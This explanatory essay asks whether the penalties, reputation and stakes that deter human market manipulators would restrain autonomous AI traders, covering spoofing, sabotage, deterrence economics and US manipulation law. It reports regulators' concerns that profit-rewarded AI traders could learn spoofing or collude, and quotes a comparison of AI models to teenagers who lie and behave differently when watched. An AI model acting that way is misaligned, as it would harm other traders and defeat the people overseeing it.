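# Would the deterrents that stop humans from manipulating markets also restrain autonomous AI traders?

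## What is market manipulation, and what is an AI trader?

Market manipulation is conduct that moves a price, or gives a false picture of supply, demand or value, to profit or to influence others. Most countries with organised exchanges forbid it, and people who do it risk fines, bans and prison. For most of market history the manipulator was a person, sometimes helped by a program that followed its author's instructions. An AI trader is software that chooses its own orders through learning or reasoning, rather than by following rules a person wrote. During 2026 several American brokers began letting ordinary customers connect AI traders to funded accounts. It is not obvious that the threat of penalties would restrain AI traders as it restrains people.

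### Orders, short positions and event contracts

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract it lists, which is a running list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, with the price and quantity of each. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will take. A trader in a hurry sells at the bid or buys at the ask, while one willing to wait adds an order to the book and may cancel it any time before it trades. Other traders watch the quantities, because a large quantity of waiting buy orders usually suggests that the price is about to rise.

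A short position makes money when a price falls. In the share market, traders usually take one by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. A trader who sells at $50 and buys back at $40 keeps $10 a share, less the borrowing fee. If the price rises, the trader loses money, and there is no limit to the possible loss.

An event contract pays a fixed sum, typically $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. A market in such contracts is called a prediction market. If a contract on a dock strike before March trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance of a strike at about 30%, and a buyer risks 30 cents to win 70. A share price depends on thousands of facts about a company, but an event contract's payout depends on only one, which a single person can sometimes change.

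### Four kinds of manipulation

Statutes draw their own lines, but it helps to sort manipulation by the means the manipulator uses.

Some manipulators use spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel before the orders trade, so that others misread supply or demand. The deceptive orders never need to trade, as the worked example below shows.

Some manipulators make real trades to move the price. In a wash trade, a trader sells to an account the same trader controls, so that a market with little activity looks busy. A trader can also push a closing price or a benchmark, the reference price on which other contracts settle. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that the Dutch trading firm Optiver did this with oil and fuel futures in March 2007. According to the CFTC, Optiver's traders first agreed to trade large quantities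 at whatever the day's settlement price was, then traded heavily in the closing minutes to push that price in their favor. Optiver paid $14 million in 2012 to settle the case.

Spreading false information is a third way to manipulate a market. In August 2000, Mark Jakob was losing money on a short sale of shares in Emulex, a network-equipment maker. He sent a news distributor a fake press release announcing that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. The shares lost more than half their value that morning before Nasdaq halted trading.

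Finally, outcome manipulation means changing the real event on which a contract pays, or the record of that event, to win the trade. Sabotage is the harmful kind. In April 2017 a man set off bombs beside the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay if the club's shares fell. A German court sentenced him to fourteen years for attempted murder.

Spoofing and wash trading require only a trading account. Planting a false story or causing an event requires the ability to act outside the market, which trading software traditionally did not have.

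### A spoofing example

Suppose a share has a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.02. Ana wants to sell 1,000 shares, and Ben, a little later, wants to buy 1,000. In a market without manipulation, both trade with a market maker, a firm that keeps both buy and sell orders open and earns the difference between their prices. Ana gets $10.00 a share, Ben pays $10.02, and the market maker earns 2 cents a share, or $20.

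Now add a spoofer, who starts with no shares.

1. The spoofer places a real order to buy 1,000 shares at $9.97 and a fake order to sell 20,000 at $10.03.
2. Other traders see the 20,000 and conclude that a big seller has arrived. They withdraw their bids at $10.00, $9.99 and $9.98.
3. Ana, afraid that the price will drop further, sells to the best bid left, which is the spoofer's at $9.97. The spoofer cancels the fake order and the quotes drift back to where they were.
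4. The spoofer then reverses the trick, with a real order to sell 1,000 shares at $10.05 and a fake order to buy 20,000 at $9.99. Sellers raise their prices, Ben buys from the spoofer at $10.05, and the spoofer cancels again.

| | Honest market | With spoofing | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, selling 1,000 | receives $10,000 | receives $9,970 | −$30 |
| Ben, buying 1,000 | pays $10,020 | pays $10,050 | −$30 |
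| Market maker | earns $20 | earns nothing | −$20 |
| Spoofer | earns nothing | earns $80 | +$80 |

The spoofer's $80 comes entirely from the other three, and nothing about the company has changed. But if a genuine buyer takes the fake sell order before the spoofer can cancel it, the spoofer has sold 20,000 shares short and loses $200 for every further cent the price rises. Spoofing suits software because each gain is small and the fake order must be cancelled quickly, and software can repeat the process hundreds of times a day.

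### Three kinds of trading software

Most automated trading still runs on fixed rules. A person writes the conditions ("if the price falls 2%, buy $100 worth") and the program carries them out. Some of these programs have spoofed, but normally because somebody wrote spoofing into them. They are not AI traders in the sense used here.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a reward. The designer specifies what the program can observe (the order book, its own holdings), what it can do (place, change or cancel an order) and how it is scored, such as by the change in the account's value after fees. The program then trades many thousands of times, usually in a simulated market, and after each round an update rule makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Nobody writes the strategy, which worries regulators because, if the score counts only profit, a dollar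 from spoofing counts as much as a dollar from good forecasting. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed this problem in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary (2024), a "deep" trading algorithm, one built on a many-layered neural network, could output a tradeable order directly, and an unconstrained pursuit of profit could lead to collusion or destabilising behaviour.

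Banks have used reinforcement learning on live orders for years, but with limited autonomy. JPMorgan's LOXM, reported in 2017, and Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden, launched in 2020, both learned how to carry out a client's order cheaply, while the client decided what to buy.

A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can use tools, which are functions for fetching data, running code or sending an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical loop, in which the agent takes in market information, stores what happened before, reasons about what to do, places trades and adjusts to the results. Older machine-learning systems in finance mostly just made forecasts, which a person or another program then acted on. A language-model agent also takes instructions in ordinary English, so the operator may specify a great deal or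 almost nothing. It has already been trained on a huge body of text, some of which describes how manipulation works and what happens to people who try it.

There is a lot of research on these agents but less proof that they make money, and the good returns reported in it deserve some suspicion. Xia and colleagues collected 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system whose orders affected its results, whether in historical data, a simulation or a live market. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit trading costs. Only 50 reported splitting their data in time order, and without such a split a system may in effect train on data from after the period it is tested on.

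### Who uses them at the end of 2026

Retail brokers have gone furthest. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), an American broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents. The customer puts money into a separate account, connects an agent, and can disconnect it with a tap. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists Claude, ChatGPT and Grok among the compatible products. The agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the separate account. The customer can tell it to trade without asking for approval.

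That customer is the agent's operator, the person or firm that deploys an AI trader and supplies its money. The company that built the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is the developer. Robinhood is neither, and it states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders. But in the same announcement it promises that support staff can review what a customer asked for and what the agent did if a trade "looks off".

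Other companies offered agentic trading too. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the broker Public's version to 31 March, the crypto exchange Coinbase's to 11 June and the broker SoFi's to late June. Robinhood kept expanding what agents could do. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company soon added options trading and gave agents more kinds of data, including technical indicators and company earnings. By that summer, according to Finder, Robinhood's agents could buy shares and trade simple options and crypto. They could not yet trade futures or event contracts, though Robinhood had announced both for later. Finder pointed readers who wanted an agent to trade futures to a rival, Webull.

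Seven Democratic members of the House, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), responded to the launch on 23 June by sending thirteen questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. They asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and whether using an outside agent relieves a broker of any of its duties. They also asked whether the SEC had analysed particular models' ability to comply with manipulation law, and whether agents trained on similar data might contribute to manipulation or herding. The members wanted answers by 31 July, but a personal blogger could find no public reply by 13 August (elmerdata.ai, 2026, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*).

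Agents can reach prediction markets without a retail broker. Polymarket, a large prediction market that settles in cryptocurrency, accepts orders from software and has published code for building language-model agents that trade there. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the trading comes from agents that reason and how much from bots that follow fixed rules. Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto analytics firm Nansen, predicted that trading through agents would be "the norm" by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*).

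Professional desks are more cautious. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep people in work for a while. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in a survey had generative AI in production, though with limited autonomy. Most of the projects that firms talk about fit that description. Man Group, a large hedge-fund manager, has a system called AlphaGPT that, according to the CFA Institute, generates and codes trading ideas and tests them on past data. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* describes a JPMorgan research note of July 2026 in which eight language-model agents shifted money between assets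 over about two decades of past data. After adjusting for risk, all eight beat a conventional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. But the models had probably read about those decades, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would trade in the future.

Traders have an interest in saying that machines cannot replace them, and some of their bosses disagree. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a June 2026 article in the trade publication Risk.net, one markets head wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Still, the evidence suggests on balance that in late 2026 a Robinhood customer could give an agent more freedom to trade than most banks would.

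### Rules written for people

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed autonomous AI in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. Breeden (2026) agreed that trading firms were for now using it mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this "could change quickly". The most immediate concern in the speech was AI's growing skill at cyber attacks. Breeden also worried that trading agents which react alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a market already under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," Breeden said, adding that a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed. The speech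 also raised the possibility of kill switches for the whole market.

The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) reported blunter remarks from Breeden, who compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. Breeden said regulators need a human who is accountable for the model. By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026), and Hall had again warned that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

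If the rules do not quite fit, more depends on what else keeps traders honest. Three things are usually thought to deter people: penalties, reputation and modest stakes. A manipulator may lose money, a licence or liberty, but penalties work only on someone who has something to lose and takes the threat into account. Brokers, employers and clients avoid a known cheat, but this works only if the trader keeps the same name from one trade to the next. Most people who could move a price or tip an outcome would win too little to justify the trouble and the risk. These modest stakes protect a market only while an attempt costs more than it is likely to bring in, which may stop being true when software can make thousands of attempts for almost nothing.

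## Why do most people who could manipulate a market not do it?

Economists usually treat penalties, reputation and modest stakes as parts of one calculation. Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not necessarily in their motives, so almost anyone might offend if the gain were large enough and the risk small enough.

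### The manipulator's calculation

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence (utility is a measure of how much a person values a result) as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment converted into money. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the formula reduces to Y − pf, where pf is the expected sanction.

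An attempt to manipulate a market can fail, and it usually costs something to make, so the calculation needs two more terms. A rational manipulator who is neutral about risk acts only if

qG − pS − C > 0

where q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is the gain if it does, p is the chance of getting caught, S is the sanction and C is the cost of the attempt. S covers everything the manipulator loses on getting caught: fines, repayment of the profit, prison, and the future business that a bad name drives away. C includes whatever the trader could have earned honestly with the same time and money.

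Suppose a trader has an even chance of making $50,000 from a scheme that costs $5,000 to set up. The chance of getting caught is 10%, and getting caught would cost the trader $1,000,000 in fines, lost earnings and reputation. Then

0.5 × $50,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 − $5,000 = −$80,000

and the trader leaves the market alone. Nearly all of the deterrence here comes from the sanction. With the other numbers fixed, the scheme would pay if the chance of getting caught fell below 2%, or if the trader had less than $200,000 to lose. The gain would have to rise above $210,000 to have the same effect.

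Becker's measure of the cost of a prison sentence helps explain who can be deterred. He adds the earnings a prisoner forgoes to the value the prisoner places on the lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside. A licensed trader on a high salary therefore faces a large penalty from prison alone, before any fine.

For a risk-neutral offender, a 10% chance of losing $1,000,000 deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $200,000. Catching people is expensive, and Becker noted that governments are therefore tempted to catch few offenders and punish them harshly. But this works only if the offender has enough to lose, because nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own.

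Becker cited state-level data on seven American felonies, in which higher conviction rates and heavier punishments were both associated with fewer offences, and the association was usually stronger for conviction rates. This is fairly weak evidence of deterrence, because courts in a state with a lot of crime may be too busy to convict a large share of offenders, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody were deterred. The findings also may not apply to market manipulation, since robbery and car theft are quite different from rigging a closing price.

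Most people do not do this sum. Becker explicitly did not assume perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, and his model also has room for a person's general willingness to break the law, which education might reduce. Someone who would feel ashamed to cheat faces a large psychic cost, which belongs in C. Economics cannot settle the matter, but I suspect conscience restrains many people who have never thought about p or S, and most readers will recognise this in themselves.

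### How many manipulators get caught?

The example's 10% chance of getting caught may be far too high. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock price manipulation*, estimated that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices and that the authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of these cases. In his thesis, *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, Putniņš estimated that roughly 300 manipulations go undetected or unprosecuted for each one prosecuted. If the chance is 1 in 301, the expected sanction in the example falls from $100,000 to about $3,300, and the scheme has an expected profit of about $16,700.

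These figures depend on a statistical model that estimates undetected manipulation from prosecuted cases in the United States and Canada. They also cover only closing prices, where a manipulative order may look much like an ordinary large trade. Still, they are a serious objection to any argument based on how rarely we hear of manipulation. On an exchange with 3,000 listed shares, 1% would mean 30 manipulated closing prices a day. Manipulation can be common even if most people never manipulate a market.

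Some evidence suggests that enforcement still matters. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that the regulator's budget strongly affects both manipulation and detection, as one would expect if more money makes manipulators more likely to be caught. *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation* (2011), by the same researchers, describes a laboratory market in which manipulators changed their strategies when detection carried a penalty, though they may have been hiding the manipulation better.

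### Why pushing a price can be expensive

Even without police, a manipulator has to contend with other traders. The economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of prediction markets, made this argument in a 2006 book chapter on foul play in such markets. In 2003 the Pentagon had dropped its planned Policy Analysis Market, which critics feared would let terrorists profit from attacks or mislead the government about them. Hanson considered a manipulator willing to lose money on trades to move a price and so influence a decision.

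Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and a manipulator buys contracts that pay $1 if it happens until the price reaches 45 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can sell a contract for 45 cents and pay out 30 cents on average, for an expected profit of 15 cents. To hold the price at 45 cents, the manipulator has to keep buying whatever such traders offer. After buying 100,000 contracts at that price, the manipulator has lost an expected $15,000 to those traders.

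Hanson treats a manipulator as just another "noise trader", someone who trades for reasons other than information about the event. Informed traders respond to more noise by trading larger amounts and doing more research, since knowledge is now more profitable. Hanson and Oprea (2009) modelled this formally in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In their model, greater uncertainty among other traders about the manipulator's target price can make prices more accurate on average. If those traders expect the manipulator to push the price up, they discount the push.

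Hanson acknowledged that average accuracy may not be what matters most. Terrorists might manipulate a market most heavily before their largest attacks, so that it predicted attacks better in general but missed the worst ones. The argument also applies only to people whose manipulative orders are filled, and spoofers try to avoid having theirs filled.

### What happens when experimenters try it

Early laboratory studies mostly supported Hanson. In one by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus for a higher median price, and the other traders adjusted for the resulting bias. But the manipulators were also restrained by having to bear their own trading losses. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) studied manipulators who did not bear those losses.

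In one experiment, eight traders traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the trading and invested according to what they thought the asset was worth. In most rounds of one treatment, there was also a manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator earned nothing from trading and was paid only for the forecasters' mistakes. Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and the best estimate from all eight clues was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the manipulation treatment it was 0.02, so prices carried essentially no information.

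Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each treatment, so I would not rely on the exact numbers.

The result still fits the theory that informed traders can correct a price only if they have enough money to outlast the person distorting it. A computer simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) is also consistent with this. A large biased trader needed about 40% of the market's capital to cause meaningful price errors, although the threshold depends on the simulation's settings.

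In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan gave manipulators a smaller advantage. Two of eight traders earned a large bonus if a group of managers, who could see the prices, chose a policy that was bad for everyone else. Prices pointed to the truth in over 90% of markets without manipulators. With manipulators, the figure was 75% when everyone knew they were there and 68% when the others knew only that they might be. Even where no manipulation happened, managers who suspected it trusted good prices too little and gave up 37% of what they could have gained.

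Outside the laboratory, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where users at the time traded in a currency they could donate to charity but not cash out. The researchers raised the price by 5 percentage points in some markets, lowered it by 5 in others, and left a third group alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.3 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

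Bots that look for mispriced contracts do much of the trading on Manifold, and they did not undo these changes. A follow-up experiment in markets whose currency could be redeemed for dollars had broadly similar results. But the average market in the main experiment had only 27 traders, and markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders or when another site had a forecast of the same event. Hanson's argument depends on informed people with money watching the market, and a small market may not have any.

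All of these experiments test whether manipulation works, which is relevant to q and C. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would choose to try it, because the manipulators were either the researchers or volunteers they had paid to do it.

### Why sabotage for profit is rare

Hanson's chapter treats sabotage separately because informed traders offer no protection against someone who changes the event being bet on. Someone could profit by betting against a company and then damaging it, but Hanson found no example of anyone who had. Investigators found nothing suspicious in the trading before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and nobody linked any trades to the Tylenol poisonings of 1982.

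Hanson's main explanation is that few people have both the skill to sabotage a company and a lot of money to bet, and the need for secrecy makes it hard to find a partner. Anyone looking for one would have to discuss a serious crime with strangers, any of whom might go to the police.

A single act of sabotage is also a poor bet, because prices move for many other reasons. Suppose a share's daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, and an act of sabotage lowers the price by 1% on average. A short seller would lose money about 31% of the time. Someone who could spread the same money over 25 independent acts would lose less than 1% of the time. But that person might need 25 saboteurs, and if each had a 2% chance of informing the police, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

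Finally, Hanson noted that little money changed hands in prediction markets, so they offered small rewards. That is less true now. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) puts monthly trading on the two largest venues at about $24 billion by April 2026, and identifies 821 accounts that apparently made $8.2 million in two months by manipulating one Bitcoin contract. Event contracts also weaken the point about noisy prices, because a saboteur who can determine the outcome on which a contract pays does not need 25 attempts. Hanson partly anticipated this problem, warning that sabotage might matter more in markets on small events that individuals can influence.

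The closest case Hanson could find was that of Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber. He had expected a $50,000 bonus and received $32,500. The U.S. Department of Justice (2006) reports in *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* that he resigned on 22 February 2002 and went straight to his broker to bet against the company. He spent more than $21,000 on put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls. At 9:30 a.m. on 4 March, a logic bomb, malicious code he had set to run at that time, began deleting files on about 1,000 of the company's computers.

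The damage cost more than $3 million to assess and repair, but the parent company's share price stayed steady and Duronio lost his whole investment. Investigators linked the code to his user account and home computer. One broker testified that Duronio had talked about getting even, and another that Duronio had insisted on betting $20,000 on a collapse within days. The court sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to repay $3.1 million.

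Duronio had the skill, but he had little capital and only one attempt, and the company was too large for his attack to move its share price. This fits Hanson's account well. The case fits Becker's model less well, because Duronio acted even though his expected payoff was negative on any sensible estimate. Revenge was presumably part of his motive. Deterrence reduces the number of people who try, but a market also needs some protection against those who are too angry or too confident to be deterred.

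Hanson's later blog post, *Market Sabotage is Rare*, describes a few more cases. In 2010 someone shorted a European company's shares and then poisoned its chief executive, who survived, and the police caught the poisoner. The schemes that came closest to succeeding involved selling a company's shares and then attacking it with ransomware or stealing its data. Hanson concluded that sabotage seems to happen only when one person can put up the money, do the harm directly and feel fairly safe from detection. The Dortmund bus bomber met the first two conditions and evidently felt fairly safe too. The judge said he had planned the attack meticulously over a long period, according to Reuters' *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence*.

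A reader of the post objected that stock traders are mostly educated people with good impulse control, while mass betting markets attract a wider range. The reader suggested looking at the history of poisoned racehorses instead, which seems a fair point about where to look for evidence. Undetected cases are a problem here too, because successful sabotage may look like an accident. The search of trades before 11 September is better evidence than a list of convictions, because investigators started from the event and looked for anyone who had profited. Hanson's first recommendation was to make sure investigators can subpoena trading records.

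### Limiting what a trader can gain from harm

Hanson also proposed a way to remove the motive for sabotage. In his example, a company runs a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. Suppose an employee on the project would gain $200 worth of professional reputation if it finished on time, and the company thinks a net benefit of $100 is enough to keep the employee honest. The company could then let the employee pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late.

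| | Project on time | Project late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | +$200 | $0 |
| Price of the contract | −$50 | −$50 |
| Payout | $0 | +$100 |
| Total | $150 | $50 |

The employee is still $100 better off if the project finishes on time. With two such contracts, the employee would total $100 either way and have no financial reason to prefer finishing on time. In general, a trader's payout from harm should not exceed their existing stake in the good outcome minus the safety margin. The company should not let employees who have no stake in success bet on failure unless it first gives them a bonus that depends on success.

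The limit works only if the company knows who the employee is and what else the employee stands to gain. Hanson mentioned that an employee could get around it by trading through several accounts or by sharing interests with somebody else. Both would be much harder for a public exchange to rule out than for an employer.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled the same setting without limits. Each trader takes a position and can then spend effort to change the odds that the project succeeds. Optimists bet on success and work for it, while pessimists bet on failure and work against it. Some of this effort is wasted because the two sides partly cancel each other out.

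When two traders push an outcome in opposite directions, their efforts usually don't cancel completely. In the model, effort shifts the logarithm of the odds, and a given shift changes a probability most when that probability is near one half. A shift of 0.4 raises a 50% chance to about 60%, but a 10% chance only to about 14%. So the trader whose own estimate is closer to 50% gains more from each unit of effort and pushes harder. An executive who reads the market's forecast then sees a probability that the market itself has changed.

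The model leaves out law enforcement, reputation and conscience. It also assumes that the effort of manipulating rises smoothly from zero, so a small push takes almost no effort and every trader with a position manipulates at least a little. Real attempts usually involve some minimum effort or discomfort, such as an afternoon's work or an awkward conversation, and this alone may stop a great many small ones.

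### The larger game

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for the idea of smart contracts, calls this style of analysis a "small-game fallacy" because it studies a simple interaction with fixed rules and then applies the result to people who are also playing much larger and longer games. A volunteer in an experiment may refuse to cheat for $10 because the other players might hear of it next week, or because of moral instincts formed in ordinary life. The larger game can also make people behave worse, by bringing in revenge, threats or group loyalty.

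Szabo applied the point to prediction markets. They create incentives to act outside the market, which people forget when they see these markets only as a way to collect information. A large enough market on when someone will die is also a market for assassination. Trades elsewhere can also reverse the incentives that a designer has set up. For example, Hanson's employee, limited to one $50 contract, might also have shorted the company's shares.

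This does not show that sabotage is common, because a rational person acts on an incentive only if it exceeds the expected sanction and the cost. Life insurance creates an incentive for murder too, but most policyholders are not murdered. Szabo's criticism does show that G has to include everything the trader could gain anywhere, and S everything the trader could lose. Much of what holds people back lies outside the market, in their careers, friendships and sense of right and wrong.

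### What the argument assumes about the trader

The case for expecting restraint depends on these premises:

1. The trader has enough to lose, in money, liberty or future earnings, for S to be large.
2. The trader has at least a rough idea of the risk of punishment, and takes it into account before acting.
3. Investigators can connect the trades, and any act outside the market, to the trader.
4. The trader keeps the same name from one deal to the next, so that a bad reputation follows.
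5. Each attempt costs the trader enough time, money or effort that small gains are not worth pursuing.
6. The trader lacks either the skill or the capital for sabotage, and would have to risk exposure by looking for accomplices.
7. The trader can make only a few attempts, and so cannot rely on averages to even out bad luck.
8. The trader does not have so much money, or so strong a reason to accept losses, that better-informed traders cannot correct the price.
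9. The trader has some reluctance to cheat that does not depend on getting caught.

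## What does the law forbid, and must someone have meant it?

Legal penalties deter only what the law forbids, and most American manipulation offences require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter. European regulators can often fine a trader without proving scienter. If an AI trader manipulates a market without being asked to by its operator, this difference may decide whether anyone faces a penalty.

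### From purpose to strict liability

Suppose a trader enters an order to sell 20,000 shares, the price dips, and the trader cancels a second later. If the trader did this to make others sell, lawyers would call that aim purpose or specific intent. A trader who saw a serious risk that others would misread the order, and went ahead anyway, was reckless. One who should have noticed the risk but didn't was negligent. Under strict liability, the effect of the order is enough, whatever the trader's state of mind.

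American courts define recklessness narrowly in this field. Traders are reckless only if they knew about the danger of misleading people, or if it was so obvious that they must have known. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while an American regulator seeking a civil penalty usually has to show only that a violation is more likely than not.

### American share markets

The main statute is the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 9(a)(2) makes it illegal to make a series of trades that creates active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell. A pension fund that sells a million shares will probably push the price down and may frighten other holders into selling, but it does not violate this section if it is selling to pay pensions. The neighbouring ban on wash trades likewise applies only when their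 purpose is to create a false appearance of activity.

Section 10(b) is broader. It bans any manipulative or deceptive device that breaks the SEC's rules. The main such rule, Rule 10b-5 (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*), covers schemes to defraud and untrue statements of important facts. Its text requires no particular state of mind, but in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff must prove an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. In 1980 the Court applied the same requirement to the SEC. The Court left open whether recklessness is enough, and the federal appeals courts have generally held that it is.

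Neither section mentions spoofing, but the authorities can still use the securities laws against it, according to the law firm King & Spalding's guide *Spoofing*. A spoofer's fake orders are never filled, but the small real trades on the other side of the market can form part of the "series of transactions" under section 9(a)(2).

The maximum penalties are the same for both sections. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2022), a person who willfully violates the Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and a firm faces a fine of up to $25 million. Someone who proves that they did not know of an SEC rule cannot go to prison for breaking it. The SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) puts the top civil penalty at $236,451 for a person and $1,182,251 for a firm. These maximums apply only to fraud, or something close to it, that also led to substantial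 losses for others or gains for the violator. A court can impose a larger penalty if the violator gained more than the maximum. Under section 9, investors who traded at an affected price can also sue the people who willfully participated, but no one else.

### Spoofing in American futures markets

Futures have their own statute, the Commodity Exchange Act, which explicitly bans spoofing. Congress added the ban in 2010 as section 4c(a)(5)(C). The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* (2024) defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". King & Spalding's guide adds that the intent must exist when the trader places the order, so a trader who decides to cancel even half a second later has not spoofed.

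The same paragraph also bans trading that shows intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, and "violating bids or offers", which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. The second ban has no mental element, and the CFTC treats it as strict liability, according to *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. Congress wrote three different standards into a few lines, so the word "intent" in the spoofing clause was probably deliberate. The strict ban is unlikely to catch an AI trader, because electronic exchanges normally match each order with the best price available.

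In its guidance *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the CFTC interprets the paragraph as requiring a degree of intent beyond recklessness for spoofing. WilmerHale reports that the agency refused to also require manipulative intent. The CFTC therefore has to prove that the trader meant to cancel the order, but not that the trader meant to move the price.

The test of intent to cancel is awkward to apply to software. Thompson Coburn's *Was that trader really 'spoofing'?* (2016), a law firm's commentary, points out that nearly every trading program contains code to cancel orders in some circumstances. If a plan to cancel under certain conditions counted as intent to cancel, almost all automated trading would be illegal, and nobody thinks Congress wanted that. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) concerned an easier case, a program designed to cancel its large orders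 whenever they were at risk of being filled. The hard cases lie between that program and an ordinary one that withdraws its quotes when the market moves.

### The general futures offences

The Commodity Exchange Act also bans manipulating, or attempting to manipulate, the price of a commodity, future or swap. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information* (2021) sets out this ban without defining "manipulate", and CFTC Rule 180.2 repeats it almost word for word. Courts and the CFTC therefore use a four-part test: the trader had the ability to influence the price, the price was artificial, the trader caused the artificial price, and the trader specifically intended to cause it. An attempt requires the same intent and some act towards carrying it out, but not an artificial price.

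The CFTC adopted Rules 180.1 and 180.2 in 2011 to reach fraud that this test misses. Rule 180.1 is modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, but its text states the required mental state. In LegalFix's copy, the rule applies to anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses a manipulative device, makes a misleading statement or engages in a fraudulent practice. This makes it the most dangerous American futures rule for an operator who did not plan any manipulation.

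Under the U.S. Code, spoofing and price manipulation carry the same criminal maximum of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, but spoofing is a crime only if the person "knowingly" violates the ban. The eCFR's *Inflation-adjusted civil monetary penalties* sets a civil maximum of $1,487,712 for each act of manipulation. For other violations, which on a plain reading include spoofing, the maximum is $206,244 in the CFTC's own proceedings and $227,220 in court. In each case, the statute allows a penalty of triple the gain instead if that is larger. The CFTC can also add a charge under Rule 180.1 to a spoofing case, as it did in a 2016 case whose opinion appears on Justia. Adding that charge raises the fixed maximum about sevenfold.

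Regulators usually raise these amounts every January. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 left them without the October price data they needed, so the 2025 figures still apply under *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB).

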